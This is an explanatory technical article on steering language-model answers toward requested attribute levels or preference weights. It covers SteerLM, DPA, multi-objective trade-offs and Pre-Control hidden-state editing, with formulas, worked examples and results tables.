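Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on Open Assistant conversations and then varied one label at a time. Raising the requested verbosity increased the mean answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising the requested complexity increased the reading grade only from 8.49 to 9.10.

The reading grade is a US school grade, which they calculated with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

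grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Adding about 1.6 words to each sentence would produce the same 0.61-grade rise. The HelpSteer complexity scale runs from children's language to experts' language, so the answers of a model that followed it closely should have changed by many grades.

The measurement may explain part of the shortfall. The formula counts syllables and sentence lengths but ignores ideas, so it can rate a difficult passage as easy if its terms are short words like "mass" and "force". But the complexity label was probably weak too, because annotators were supposed to judge complexity largely by vocabulary and sentence structure, which the formula partly captures, and they agree less on complexity than on verbosity. The subject of a question also limits the vocabulary of any answer. If the training data seldom contain both a child's and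 an expert's answer to similar questions, the model has few chances to learn what the label changes.

Training on numbers can control reading level much better than this when the labels are exact. In *MedReadCtrl*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on instructions to rewrite a text "with a readability score around" a stated number. Formulas computed the scores, so the labels were free of annotator disagreement. To test the model, the researchers requested each grade from 1 to 12 and averaged the gap between the requested and measured grades over four readability formulas. On medical texts from three datasets, the average gap was 2.00 grades, compared with 2.36 for GPT-4. On the easiest dataset, it was 1.39, compared with 1.59. Llama 3 without this training produced almost the same reading level whatever grade was requested.

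The comparison with SteerLM isn't entirely fair, because Tran and colleagues' model rewrites short passages, while SteerLM answers open questions. Their labels also came from the kind of formula later used to score the results. Experts rated the model's texts clearer than GPT-4's (4.52 versus 3.87 out of 5), but no patients took part. The model had also learned to reach high grade levels partly by writing more. At grade 2, it turned a doctor's note about a follow-up into a promise to see the patient again in three months. At grade 11, it turned the same note into a sentence of about thirty words on assessing the condition and adjusting the treatment. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that readability and verbosity sometimes get mixed up at the higher levels.

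### What happened when a label was missing

Wang and colleagues retrained the model with the HelpSteer labels removed one at a time to find out what each contributed. They measured helpfulness with MT Bench and correctness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often lead people and models to repeat common falsehoods. The TruthfulQA score is the share of probability the model assigns to true answers.

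| Labels missing from training | MT Bench (1 to 10) | TruthfulQA | Reading grade | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.5613 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.5754 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.5474 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.5381 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.5374 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.5217 | 8.33 | 1,022 |
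| All five HelpSteer labels | 6.90 | 0.5393 | 7.95 | 825 |
| All labels | 6.29 | 0.4930 | 7.85 | 604 |

The correctness label mattered most for MT Bench. Removing it lowered the score from 7.54 to 6.92, almost as much as removing all five labels. The answers also became more complex. Their reading grade rose by 0.33, more than half the change produced by varying the complexity label across its whole range. Wang and colleagues warn that a model could learn to sound knowledgeable without being correct.

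Removing the helpfulness label raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.5613 to 0.5754. Wang and colleagues conclude that training explicitly for helpfulness can make answers somewhat less correct, and that RLHF for helpfulness alone might do the same. The rise is small, and showing that it wasn't due to chance would require repeated training runs.

They also argue that each label controls its own attribute, because removing a label worsened the measure for that attribute. The table supports this for the two descriptive attributes. Of the five models trained with one label removed, the one without verbosity gave the shortest answers and the one without complexity had the lowest reading grade. The evidence for correctness is less clear, since TruthfulQA scores fell further without the verbosity, complexity or coherence label than without the correctness label. A model trained on these labels seems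 to use them jointly, so changing one number can also affect other attributes.

### Why the default fell from 4 to 2

With HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues lowered the default targets for complexity and verbosity from 4 to 2. The definitions of the scores had barely changed, but the average rated answer had grown from 497 to 1,493 characters. When answers are fuller overall, a high verbosity score is more likely to indicate padding.

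On the same MT Bench questions, answers averaged 1,193 characters at verbosity 4 in 2023 and 1,444 characters at verbosity 2 in 2024. A user who kept the old setting with the new model would have asked for much longer answers than before.

The meaning of a label depends on two datasets. The scoring model learns from the ratings which answers deserve a 2, and the language model learns from the labelled conversations what to write after a 2. Changing the conversations can change the answers even if the ratings stay the same. Wang and colleagues used the same base model and scoring model to train two versions of SteerLM, one on Open Assistant and the other on Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 conversations mostly written by other language models. The Open Assistant version averaged 1,001 characters per answer and the Daring Anteater version 1,444, presumably with the same default scores requested.

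The meaning of a numeric target depends on the data used to train the model. A score of 4 meant "fully helpful" in HelpSteer but was below the middle of the 0-to-9 scale in the original SteerLM. Even if the scale stays the same, a developer who updates the training conversations has to measure again what each setting produces.

### SteerLM 2.0 and a distribution to aim for

Along with HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues published SteerLM 2.0 to address the lack of enforcement. They first define how often an ideal model would write each possible answer y to a question x, given the requested scores a. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives this target distribution:

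P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) ÷ Z

- P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes the answer when nobody has requested any scores. It keeps the target close to normal, fluent text.
- P(a | x, y) is the probability that the answer has the requested scores, according to the scoring model.
- Z is the sum of P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

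Suppose the ordinary model writes answer A three times as often as answer B, but B is six times as likely to have the requested scores. Then B is twice as common as A in the target distribution.

The scoring model predicts a single number for each attribute, but the formula needs a probability for each level. Wang and colleagues convert the number into probabilities with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range 0 to 1. They rescale the predicted score to a value r in that range and set the curve's two parameters to 24r and 24 − 24r. The total of 24 matches the spread in their training data. If the five levels each take a fifth of the range, an answer with a predicted complexity of 2 has a 67 percent probability of being a 2, and about 16 percent each of being a 1 or a 3.

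Nobody can add up all possible answers, so Wang and colleagues train a model Q to approximate the target. Q starts as a copy of the original SteerLM model, Q′. For each of 20,000 prompts, Q′ writes ten answers, and each answer i gets two numbers:

wᵢ ∝ P(a | x, yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) ÷ Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

bᵢ ∝ Q(yᵢ | a, x) ÷ Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

For each answer, wᵢ is its share under the target and bᵢ is its share under the model in training. Each set of shares adds up to 1 over the ten answers. Dividing by Q′ corrects for answers that Q′ generates unusually often. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to wᵢ − bᵢ. At the start every b is 0.1, so an answer with w = 0.3 becomes more likely and one with w = 0.02 becomes less likely. The original method did not adjust the probabilities of the model's own answers in this way.

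Even a perfect match with the target distribution wouldn't guarantee the requested score. Suppose a user asks for complexity 1, and the ordinary model writes four answers with a predicted complexity of 2 for every one with a predicted complexity of 1. By the same conversion, the simpler answers have a 64 percent probability of being labeled 1, and the more complex answers have a 16 percent probability. Since the more complex answers are four times as common, both kinds are equally common in the target, and its average complexity is 1.5. Bayes' rule weights answers by how likely they are to have received the label and by how often the ordinary model writes them. The squared-distance penalty from the first section would favor only the simpler answers.

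The published test provides little evidence about numeric control, because Wang and colleagues trained SteerLM 2.0 for only one set of target scores (4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity). They didn't test whether answers came any closer to the targets when other levels were requested. The MT Bench score rose from 8.17 with the original method to 8.24 after one round and 8.28 after two. TruthfulQA stayed at about 0.59, and scores on two other benchmarks of helpfulness were flat or slightly lower.

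### Rewards, words and symbols in place of labels

Newer work also uses rewards based on the model's output. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples often fails to give consistent control over subtle differences in style, such as between positive and very positive. It therefore adds a round of reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how well a sentence matches the requested intensity. *RephQA* (2025), which studies answers to public health questions, uses no label. Its reward is higher when an answer is closer to a sixth-grade reading level and contains fewer professional terms. The target is fixed during training, so a different reading level would need a different reward and more training.

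Other researchers doubt that a list of scores is the best way to make a request. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, fine-tuned a small open model on the same conversations in two versions, one with a SteerLM-style list of features and levels and the other with a plain-language instruction. The plain-language instruction made the requested concept appear more strongly in the answers. This may be because the model had already been trained extensively on ordinary words before fine-tuning but had to learn the new list of labels from scratch. But Castillo and colleagues say that their set-up favored the plain-language instruction, and they measured how strongly a concept appeared, not whether it appeared at a requested level.

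In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are poor at interpreting exact numbers in a prompt. Their objection applies most to methods that insert continuous reward values, where a model must work out that 0.71 is close to 0.73. SteerLM has only five or ten levels, and a model can learn each digit as a separate symbol. Cheng and colleagues replace the numbers with a single symbol that stands for a pattern of preferences, such as caring more about humor than helpfulness. But in every pattern, a higher score on any attribute counts as an improvement, so a user can't ask for a complexity of 1.

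The numbers in a training prompt can also be weights. In *One Model for All* (2026), each prompt begins with a weight for each of several objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, in a format much like a SteerLM label.

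## Stating a direction in place of a level

Instead of asking for particular scores, a user can give a model a direction, such as "more helpful and less wordy", with a weight for how much each part counts. The weights express a trade-off without specifying a level. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed such a method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), and tested it on helpfulness and verbosity. They used ratings that another group, at Nvidia, had collected for HelpSteer.

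### From a direction to an answer

DPA needs a scoring model, which Wang, Lin and colleagues trained on HelpSteer and on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. They started from Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and gave it ten outputs, one for each of the five attributes in each dataset. All scores run from 0 to 100. The verbosity score comes from the HelpSteer output, which predicts the ratings of Nvidia's annotators. The helpfulness score is the average of four UltraFeedback outputs, which predict GPT-4's ratings of instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

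A user's direction is a pair of weights, v₁ and v₂, and the best answer is the one with the highest total:

R = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity, where v₁² + v₂² = 1

The condition on the squares makes the pair a unit vector, an arrow of length 1. Doubling both weights would not change the ranking of answers, so fixing the length gives each preference exactly one pair of numbers. With the direction (0.8, −0.6), losing one point of verbosity counts as much as gaining 0.75 points of helpfulness.

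Suppose a long summary of *Romeo and Juliet* scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 70 and 40. Under the direction (0.8, −0.6), the long summary gets 64 − 42 = 22 and the shorter one gets 56 − 24 = 32, so the shorter one wins. Under (1, 0), where only helpfulness counts, the long one wins. One can also write the direction as an angle, where 0 degrees is pure helpfulness and negative angles penalize verbosity. The two summaries tie at about −18 degrees.

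The weights go into the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the conversation. RLHFlow, the project that released the trained model, provides a sentence with an instruction to maximise a "weighted rating" and a blank for each weight. The helpfulness weight can be at most 100, and RLHFlow advises against setting it below 71. It suggests starting at an angle such as −15 degrees, which gives weights of about 97 for helpfulness and −26 for verbosity.

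These limits match the training range of 0 to −45 degrees. Wang, Lin and colleagues left out positive weights for verbosity because more helpful answers already tend to be longer. A user who wants extra detail can therefore only set the verbosity weight to zero, which doesn't guarantee a more detailed answer.

Training took four rounds. From the second round on, each round had these steps:

1. The model from the previous round receives a prompt with five random directions and writes 16 answers for each.
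2. The scoring model rates the answers, and the one with the highest total for its direction is kept. The other 15 are thrown away.
3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on the winning answers, with the direction in the system prompt.

The first round needed a model that could already vary its answers on request, so Wang, Lin and colleagues trained one with SteerLM and had it write 80 answers per prompt for different combinations of scores. In every round, about 15 percent of the training data was original UltraFeedback answers, to keep the model from losing other skills.

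Unlike SteerLM, DPA trains the model almost entirely on its highest-scoring answers. The model learns to associate a direction such as (0.8, −0.6) with the best answer it could find under those weights, and it already writes such answers more often when the next round begins.

### The results on Mistral-7B

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested ten directions on 2,000 prompts and plotted the average helpfulness and verbosity for each. They compared DPA with SteerLM and with Zephyr-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate scoring model, and gives the user no setting to adjust. For each result from SteerLM or DPO, some DPA setting did better on both helpfulness and brevity, from the first round onwards. Every further round improved DPA's trade-off between the two.

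The same scoring model picked the training answers and measured these results, which favors DPA. DPA did less well on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. It still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their scoring model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences.

The comparison with SteerLM also changes two things at once. DPA uses directions instead of levels, and it was trained through repeated rounds of selection, while the SteerLM model was only trained to imitate the dataset. Selection alone could explain much of the gain. A fairer test would use the same repeated selection to train a model to follow levels, keeping whichever of 16 answers came closest to the requested scores.

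The SteerLM requests were also hard to meet. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose five verbosity values and paired each with the highest helpfulness score in UltraFeedback at that verbosity. A score that one answer reached on one prompt may be impossible to reach on most others.

### Requests that no answer can meet

The main reason Wang, Lin and colleagues give for preferring directions is that a user can request a combination of scores that no answer can reach. Their example is a user who asks SteerLM to summarize *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. A few words may not be enough to summarize the play well, in which case no answer has both scores. The user can't know this in advance, and SteerLM may respond unpredictably because its training data contain no such case. A direction avoids this problem because some attainable answer always has the highest total.

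This is a good objection to SteerLM, which relies on having seen text with similar labels, but a weaker objection to levels in general. A method that minimises the distance to a target also has a best answer for every request, namely the closest one it can write, even if the target is impossible.

Stating a direction as weights also leaves the user unable to tell which answer will come out. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a power system whose operator wants to double the average output. Doubling the weight on output won't necessarily do it, because results need not change in proportion to weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) notes that setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than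 choosing among real alternatives. Decision analysts therefore usually show people the alternatives before asking what they prefer. For a chatbot, this would mean showing a user a few answers of different lengths.

### An answer that no direction selects

Suppose a model can write only three answers to a question. Brevity here is the opposite of verbosity, and both scores run from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

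| Answer | Helpfulness | Brevity | Total if helpfulness has weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, long and thorough | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B, a compromise | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C, a few words | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

No answer beats B on both attributes. A is longer and C is less helpful, so all three are on the Pareto front. Many users would probably want B, but no weighted sum selects it. If helpfulness has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

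A: 0.1 + 0.8w

B: 0.45

C: 0.9 − 0.8w

The totals for A and C always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and B, whose total is always 0.45, is never selected. Any w above 0.5 selects A, any w below 0.5 selects C, and the two tie at exactly 0.5. DPA's training range gives helpfulness at least as much weight as brevity, so every setting would select A except the last, −45 degrees, where A and C tie. Training would discard B whenever A was among the 16 answers.

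A target of (0.5, 0.5) selects B. B's squared distance from the target is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, while A and C are both at 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The target also selects B under any other positive weights, because B is closer to it on both attributes.

The result is less clear if the user asks for high scores on both attributes. No answer scores close to 0.9 on both, so choosing one for a target of (0.9, 0.9) requires deciding which shortfall matters more.

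| Answer | Penalty for target (0.9, 0.9), equal weights | Penalty when helpfulness counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 | 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 |
| B | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.6075 + 0.2025 = 0.81 |
| C | 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 | 1.92 + 0 = 1.92 |

With equal weights B is closest, but A is closest once helpfulness counts more than about 2.2 times as much as brevity. Targets therefore still need weights. If a system accepts only levels, as SteerLM does, the user can't specify which target would be worse to miss, and the training data determine this instead.

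The drawback of a modest target is that it can reject a better answer. Suppose the model learns to write a fourth answer, D, which scores 0.7 on both attributes. D is better than B on both, but the target (0.5, 0.5) still selects B, because D overshoots by 0.2 on each attribute and has a penalty of 0.08. This is a problem for helpfulness but not for complexity, where a user may want a middle level.

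Roijers and colleagues describe one remedy, the Tchebycheff function. The user sets a reference point at least as good as anything attainable, and the function selects the answer whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. A tiny extra term breaks ties. With a reference point of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.9 for A and C and 0.55 for B, so the function selects B. If D becomes available, the function selects D instead, because its largest shortfall is only 0.3. With suitable weights, the function can select any answer on the Pareto front.

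A method can also combine levels and directions. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) lets a user fix the level of some attributes while training pushes the others as high as possible. People often think about length this way, as when they have room for one paragraph and want it to be as helpful as possible. In the example, a user who wanted the most helpful answer with a brevity of at least 0.4 would get B.

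### Why weighted sums miss part of the front

On a plot of helpfulness against brevity, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. The answer with the highest total is the last attainable one that the line touches as it slides outwards. If the front has a dent, the line last touches a point on either side of the dent and never one at the bottom. Changing the weights doesn't help, because it only tilts the line. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses the same geometry to explain why fixed weights can miss good trade-offs when training language models.

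In general, a weighted sum with no negative weights can select an answer only if no random mixture of attainable answers has a higher average on every attribute. B fails this test because an even mixture of A and C averages 0.5 on both attributes. If B scored 0.6 on both, any helpfulness weight between 0.375 and 0.625 would select it.

Roijers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mining company that can dig at one site for one mineral, at another for a second mineral, or at a third for smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site to serve different customers, even though one of the other sites could be worth more whatever the prices of the two minerals. This preference is rational, but it can't be expressed as a weighted sum of the two amounts.

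How much this matters for language models depends on the shape of their fronts. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that trying many weights covers a significant part of the front, which is true if the dents are small. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), on combining specialized models, warns that large regions may remain out of reach. Its search method compares whole lists of scores instead of weighted sums, and users can apply their preferences to the solutions it finds.

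### Tossing a coin between answers

Because its output is partly random, a language model can in effect choose between A and C at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a proof that, for decision problems in general, mixing two strategies at random gives the average of their results, weighted by the probability of each. An even mix of A and C averages (0.5, 0.5), and other mixes give the other points on the straight line between them. Judged by averages, the dent disappears and B is no longer on the front, because the even mix is better on both attributes.

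But each user still receives either A or C, never the average. Hayes and colleagues distinguish between valuing the average result and valuing each result separately before averaging those values. Valuing the average result suits a commuter who cares about total travel time over a year. Valuing each result separately is better for a patient, who lives with the outcome of one treatment and would probably object to having it chosen at random. A person who asks one question is more like the patient.

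The distinction determines whether a formula should average the penalties or the scores. If a system scores every answer against the target (0.5, 0.5) and then averages the penalties, the coin toss gets 0.32, which is much worse than B's 0.005. If it averages the scores first and then compares them with the target, the coin toss gets a penalty of zero and ranks above B.

*One Model for All* introduces Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which uses the numbers at the start of a prompt as weights in the usual sum. Training also penalizes the model if its average scores stray too far from those numbers, so a weight of 0.7 on humor is also a target of 0.7 for the average humor score. Because the average covers all prompts, a model could meet that target by being very funny on some questions and entirely serious on others. The numbers must also add up to 1, so a user can't set a target of 0.9 for two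 attributes at once.

### Methods that take weights at the time of use

Before DPA, the standard way to serve users with different weights was to train a separate model for each setting. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) train one model for all settings, as DPA does, but replace DPA's best-of-16 selection with a comparison of two answers. For every training prompt, the system draws random weights that add up to 1 and writes them in front of the question. The model writes two answers, and separate scoring models rate them without seeing the weights. A DPO step then makes the answer with the higher weighted total more likely and the other less likely.

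They tested the method on Google's PaLM 2 with two pairs of conflicting attributes. The first pair was helpfulness and harmlessness. The second, for summaries of online posts, was overall quality, which favored fuller summaries, and factual support from the source, which favored shorter ones. Across 11 weight settings, the method gave better trade-offs between the attributes than all but one of the other methods. The exception, which merges the parameters of two specialist models, reached higher scores on each single attribute but did worse when both mattered.

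Another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then compared 1,000 answers. An answer won if Gemini rated it better on one attribute and at least as good on the other, regardless of the order in which the answers were presented. The new method's win rates were 3 to 15 percent higher than those of the other methods. This is useful independent evidence because Gemini was not used in training.

The model's response to weights depended heavily on which weights were used in training. When training on helpfulness and harmlessness used mostly extreme weights, the model could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. When training on summaries used mostly balanced weights, the model wrote nearly the same kind of summary at every setting. Gupta and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing a suitable mix of weights for each task, but they say that weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee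 them".

*One Model for All* reports more exact figures for MOC, from tests on Llama models with 11 weight settings. Kendall's tau measures how closely the order of the results matches the order of the requested weights, and is 1 when they match perfectly. The hypervolume is the area of the plot that a method's results cover, so it grows when the front moves outwards or spreads out.

| Method | Kendall's tau, humor and helpfulness | Kendall's tau, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humor and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
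|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context (scores written in the prompt) | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Rewarded Soups (merged specialist models) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.10 | 8.91 |
| A separate model for each of five settings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.77 | 9.05 |

Older methods also achieved perfect order. MOC's advantage was its front, by a large margin for humor and a small one for harmlessness. Rewards-in-Context had the worst order in both tests. It is the closest to SteerLM, because it translates weights into scores and puts them in the prompt. Kendall's tau measures only whether scores are in the right order, so a model could get a perfect 1.00 even if its humor score barely moved.

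Users also need the steps between settings to be reasonably even. Equal steps in weight needn't produce equal steps in the result, so *SURF* (2026) chooses weights that spread the results evenly along the front. *MATO* (2026) applies weights as the model writes, without extra training, by computing the next-token scores for each preference separately and combining them according to the weights. One test moved the weight from helpfulness to humor in steps of 0.2. Writing the weights into an ordinary prompt gave good but poorly spaced answers, probably because a model not trained to follow weights responds to the request for both qualities but not to how much each should count. MATO spread its answers better than the other methods without training, and the trained methods also gave smooth fronts.

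### Where the conflict comes from

All of these methods assume that the user has to give something up. Sometimes the task makes this unavoidable, however well the model is trained. A three-word summary of *Romeo and Juliet* can't contain the plot, and no answer can both fully help someone use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller and refuse to help.

Other conflicts come from the data. A scoring model with a length bias gives short answers lower helpfulness scores, even when they contain everything the reader needs. The front then shows a trade-off between helpfulness and brevity that readers wouldn't notice. The link between verbosity and helpfulness nearly vanished from the first HelpSteer dataset to the second, so how much helpfulness a short answer appears to lose depends partly on whose answers people rated.

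A conflict can also come from the model. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained several small models to solve math problems accurately, clearly and concisely. They used the same problems and rewards for every model and tried ten ways of combining the three scores. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the ten methods made answers clearer and shorter while accuracy fell from an early peak. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten improved accuracy, clarity and conciseness.

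Training on several attributes at once caused most of the loss in accuracy. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5 on an equal mix of all three attributes, its accuracy fell 14.1 points from its peak and finished at 35.9 percent. When they trained it for accuracy alone, accuracy fell only 5.9 points and finished at 53.5 percent.

Their explanation starts from the answers a model already writes. In one small training step, the change in an attribute's average score is approximately:

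change in attribute ≈ step size × covariance between the attribute's score and the weighted total

An attribute's covariance with the total score is positive if answers with a high total also tend to score high on that attribute. Suppose a model has two ways of answering a math problem. A full solution scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.3 for conciseness, and a bare guess scores 0.4 and 0.8. With equal weights the guess has the higher total, 1.2 against 0.9, so training favors guessing and accuracy falls. A better model might also write a short solution that scores 0.6 and 0.8. Its total of 1.4 is the highest of the three, so training can shorten the answers without making them less accurate.

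The formula predicts only the next step. On the math problems the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy still fell from its peak, so something else must have contributed. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall at solutions that satisfy the easier goals, and that this is more likely in some models than in others.

Scoring models differ in the same way. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adjusts a scoring model's balance between favoring answers and favoring refusals by showing it examples. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on one fell as accuracy on the other rose, but some settings of Qwen3 4B had high accuracy on both.

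The DPA results also suggest that part of the conflict between helpfulness and brevity came from the model. The front improved with every round while the prompts and the scoring model stayed the same, so the earlier models can't have been at the limit of what the task allowed. A front measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to which targets are impossible. A single answer that has both levels is enough to show that they are compatible, and a person can write it if the model can't.

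When the model or its training is at fault, adjusting the weights during training can recover some of what was lost. Lu and Jiang's method raises an attribute's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal drops below a set value. In the method's strongest setting on Qwen2.5, accuracy ended up with 74 percent of the total weight. The final score rose from 35.8 to 43.5 percent, while the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

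## Pre-Control and edits to the model's internal state

SteerLM and DPA both need a specially trained language model. Pre-Control, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, edits a model's internal state while it writes, without retraining it. It uses the squared-distance formula from the first section to steer answers toward target levels.

The hidden state is the set of internal numbers that determine the probabilities for the next token, so changing it changes what the model is likely to write. Before the answer is finished and can be scored, Pre-Control has to find a change that will lead to the requested scores.

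### Predicting the score of an unfinished answer

Pre-Control solves this with a small additional network, the value function V. Given the hidden state hₜ after t tokens, V(hₜ) predicts the average final score of all the answers the model might still write. It has one output for each attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, V should predict higher complexity after "Gravity is the curvature of spacetime" than after "Gravity pulls things down".

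To create training data, Zhang and colleagues had the language model answer about 10,000 HelpSteer2 prompts once each, and a scoring model rated the finished answers. Finding the true average score for an unfinished answer would require completing it many times and scoring every version. Using the score of the one finished answer takes much less computation but is noisier, because the same opening could have led to a different score.

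Temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, mixes that final score with the network's own predictions from later in the same answer. The mixture is called the return. If an answer has T tokens and a final score of r, the return after t tokens is:

Gₜ = (1 − λ) × [V(hₜ₊₁) + λV(hₜ₊₂) + λ²V(hₜ₊₃) + …] + λ^(T−t−1) × r

The sum in brackets stops one token before the end. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between V(hₜ) and Gₜ.

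The number λ sets the mixture, from 0, where the network learns only from its prediction one token later, to 1, where it learns only from the final score. Zhang and colleagues used 0.9, so with three tokens to go, the next two predictions have weights of 0.1 and 0.09, and the final score has a weight of 0.81. If those predictions are 0.4 and 0.5 and the answer scores 0.75, the return is 0.04 + 0.045 + 0.6075, or about 0.69. A network that had predicted 0.5 at this point would learn to predict a higher score.

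The final score has almost no direct weight early in a long answer. With 100 tokens to go, its weight is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003. At that point, the network learns from its predictions for the next few dozen tokens. Those depend on predictions closer to the end, so information about the final score spreads backwards as training repeats. The whole process took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

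### One update by hand

At each token, Pre-Control compares the predicted scores with the targets τ and moves the hidden state to bring them closer:

h ← h − α × ∇[w₁(V₁(h) − τ₁)² + … + wₘ(Vₘ(h) − τₘ)²]

∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the quantity in brackets grows fastest, so subtracting it makes the quantity smaller. The step size α determines how far the hidden state moves. Pre-Control repeats the update until the predictions are very close to the targets. The model then generates the next token from the edited state.

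A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but suppose it has only two, h = (1, 2), and the predicted complexity is 0.2h₁ + 0.1h₂. That gives 0.4. The user wants complexity 1 on the scale from 0 to 4, which is 0.25, so the gap is 0.15. With a step size of 2:

gradient = 2 × 0.15 × (0.2, 0.1) = (0.06, 0.03)

new h = (1, 2) − 2 × (0.06, 0.03) = (0.88, 1.94)

new predicted complexity = 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 1.94 = 0.37

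The gap has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.12, and each further update would remove another fifth of it. If the prediction had been below the target, the same formula would have raised it.

A second attribute makes this harder. Suppose the predicted helpfulness is 0.1h₁ + 0.3h₂, which is 0.7 at the start, and the user wants 1. The gradient for both attributes together is (0.06, 0.03) + (−0.06, −0.18) = (0, −0.15), so the hidden state moves to (1, 2.3). Predicted helpfulness rises to 0.79, but predicted complexity also rises, from 0.40 to 0.43, when it should fall. More updates would eventually meet both targets, at h = (−0.5, 3.5), but that is much further from the starting state.

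Large edits are risky because Zhang and colleagues trained the value function on unedited hidden states. After a large edit, the value function could predict scores that match the targets even though the finished answer misses them. They acknowledge that a value function this small can miss some of what the scoring model measures. They also edit only the model's final layer, and suggest that editing several layers might give finer control.

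### How often an answer hits five targets at once

Zhang and colleagues tested Pre-Control on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. They used HelpSteer2 and Code-UltraFeedback, a dataset of programming requests with scores for efficiency, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability. All the scores in the experiment came from ArmoRM, a scoring model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained only its last layer, on 19 kinds of rating from eight datasets (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024).

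An answer counted as a success only if all five scores matched their targets. The comparison included three other ways of editing the hidden state and a prompt that stated the target scores. One of these editing methods, RE-Control, also uses a value function but pushes scores in one direction without a target. The table gives the results for Llama, with HelpSteer2 targets in the order helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity. Distance is the sum of the five gaps between the scores and the targets.

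| Target | Success with prompting | Success with the best other edit | Success with Pre-Control | Distance without control | Distance with Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 5.39% | 5.39% | 7.96% | 2.19 | 2.16 |
| HelpSteer2: 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.47% | 5.84% | 6.60% | 2.76 | 2.63 |
| HelpSteer2: 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 1.20% | 1.36% | 1.81% | 3.12 | 3.02 |
| Code: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.80% | 13.63% | 17.46% | 2.29 | 2.08 |
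| Code: 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 | 1.85% | 2.06% | 2.77% | 2.24 | 2.17 |
| Code: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6.06% | 16.67% | 30.68% | 2.95 | 1.95 |

Pre-Control had the highest success rate for all six targets on both models, but most of the rates are low. For the first target, the percentages are consistent with 34 successes out of 427 answers, compared with 23 for prompting. That difference of 11 answers could easily be due to chance, although chance is a less likely explanation for Pre-Control having the highest rate on every target. The average distance from the first target barely changed, so most users would not notice that the answers were closer to what they requested.

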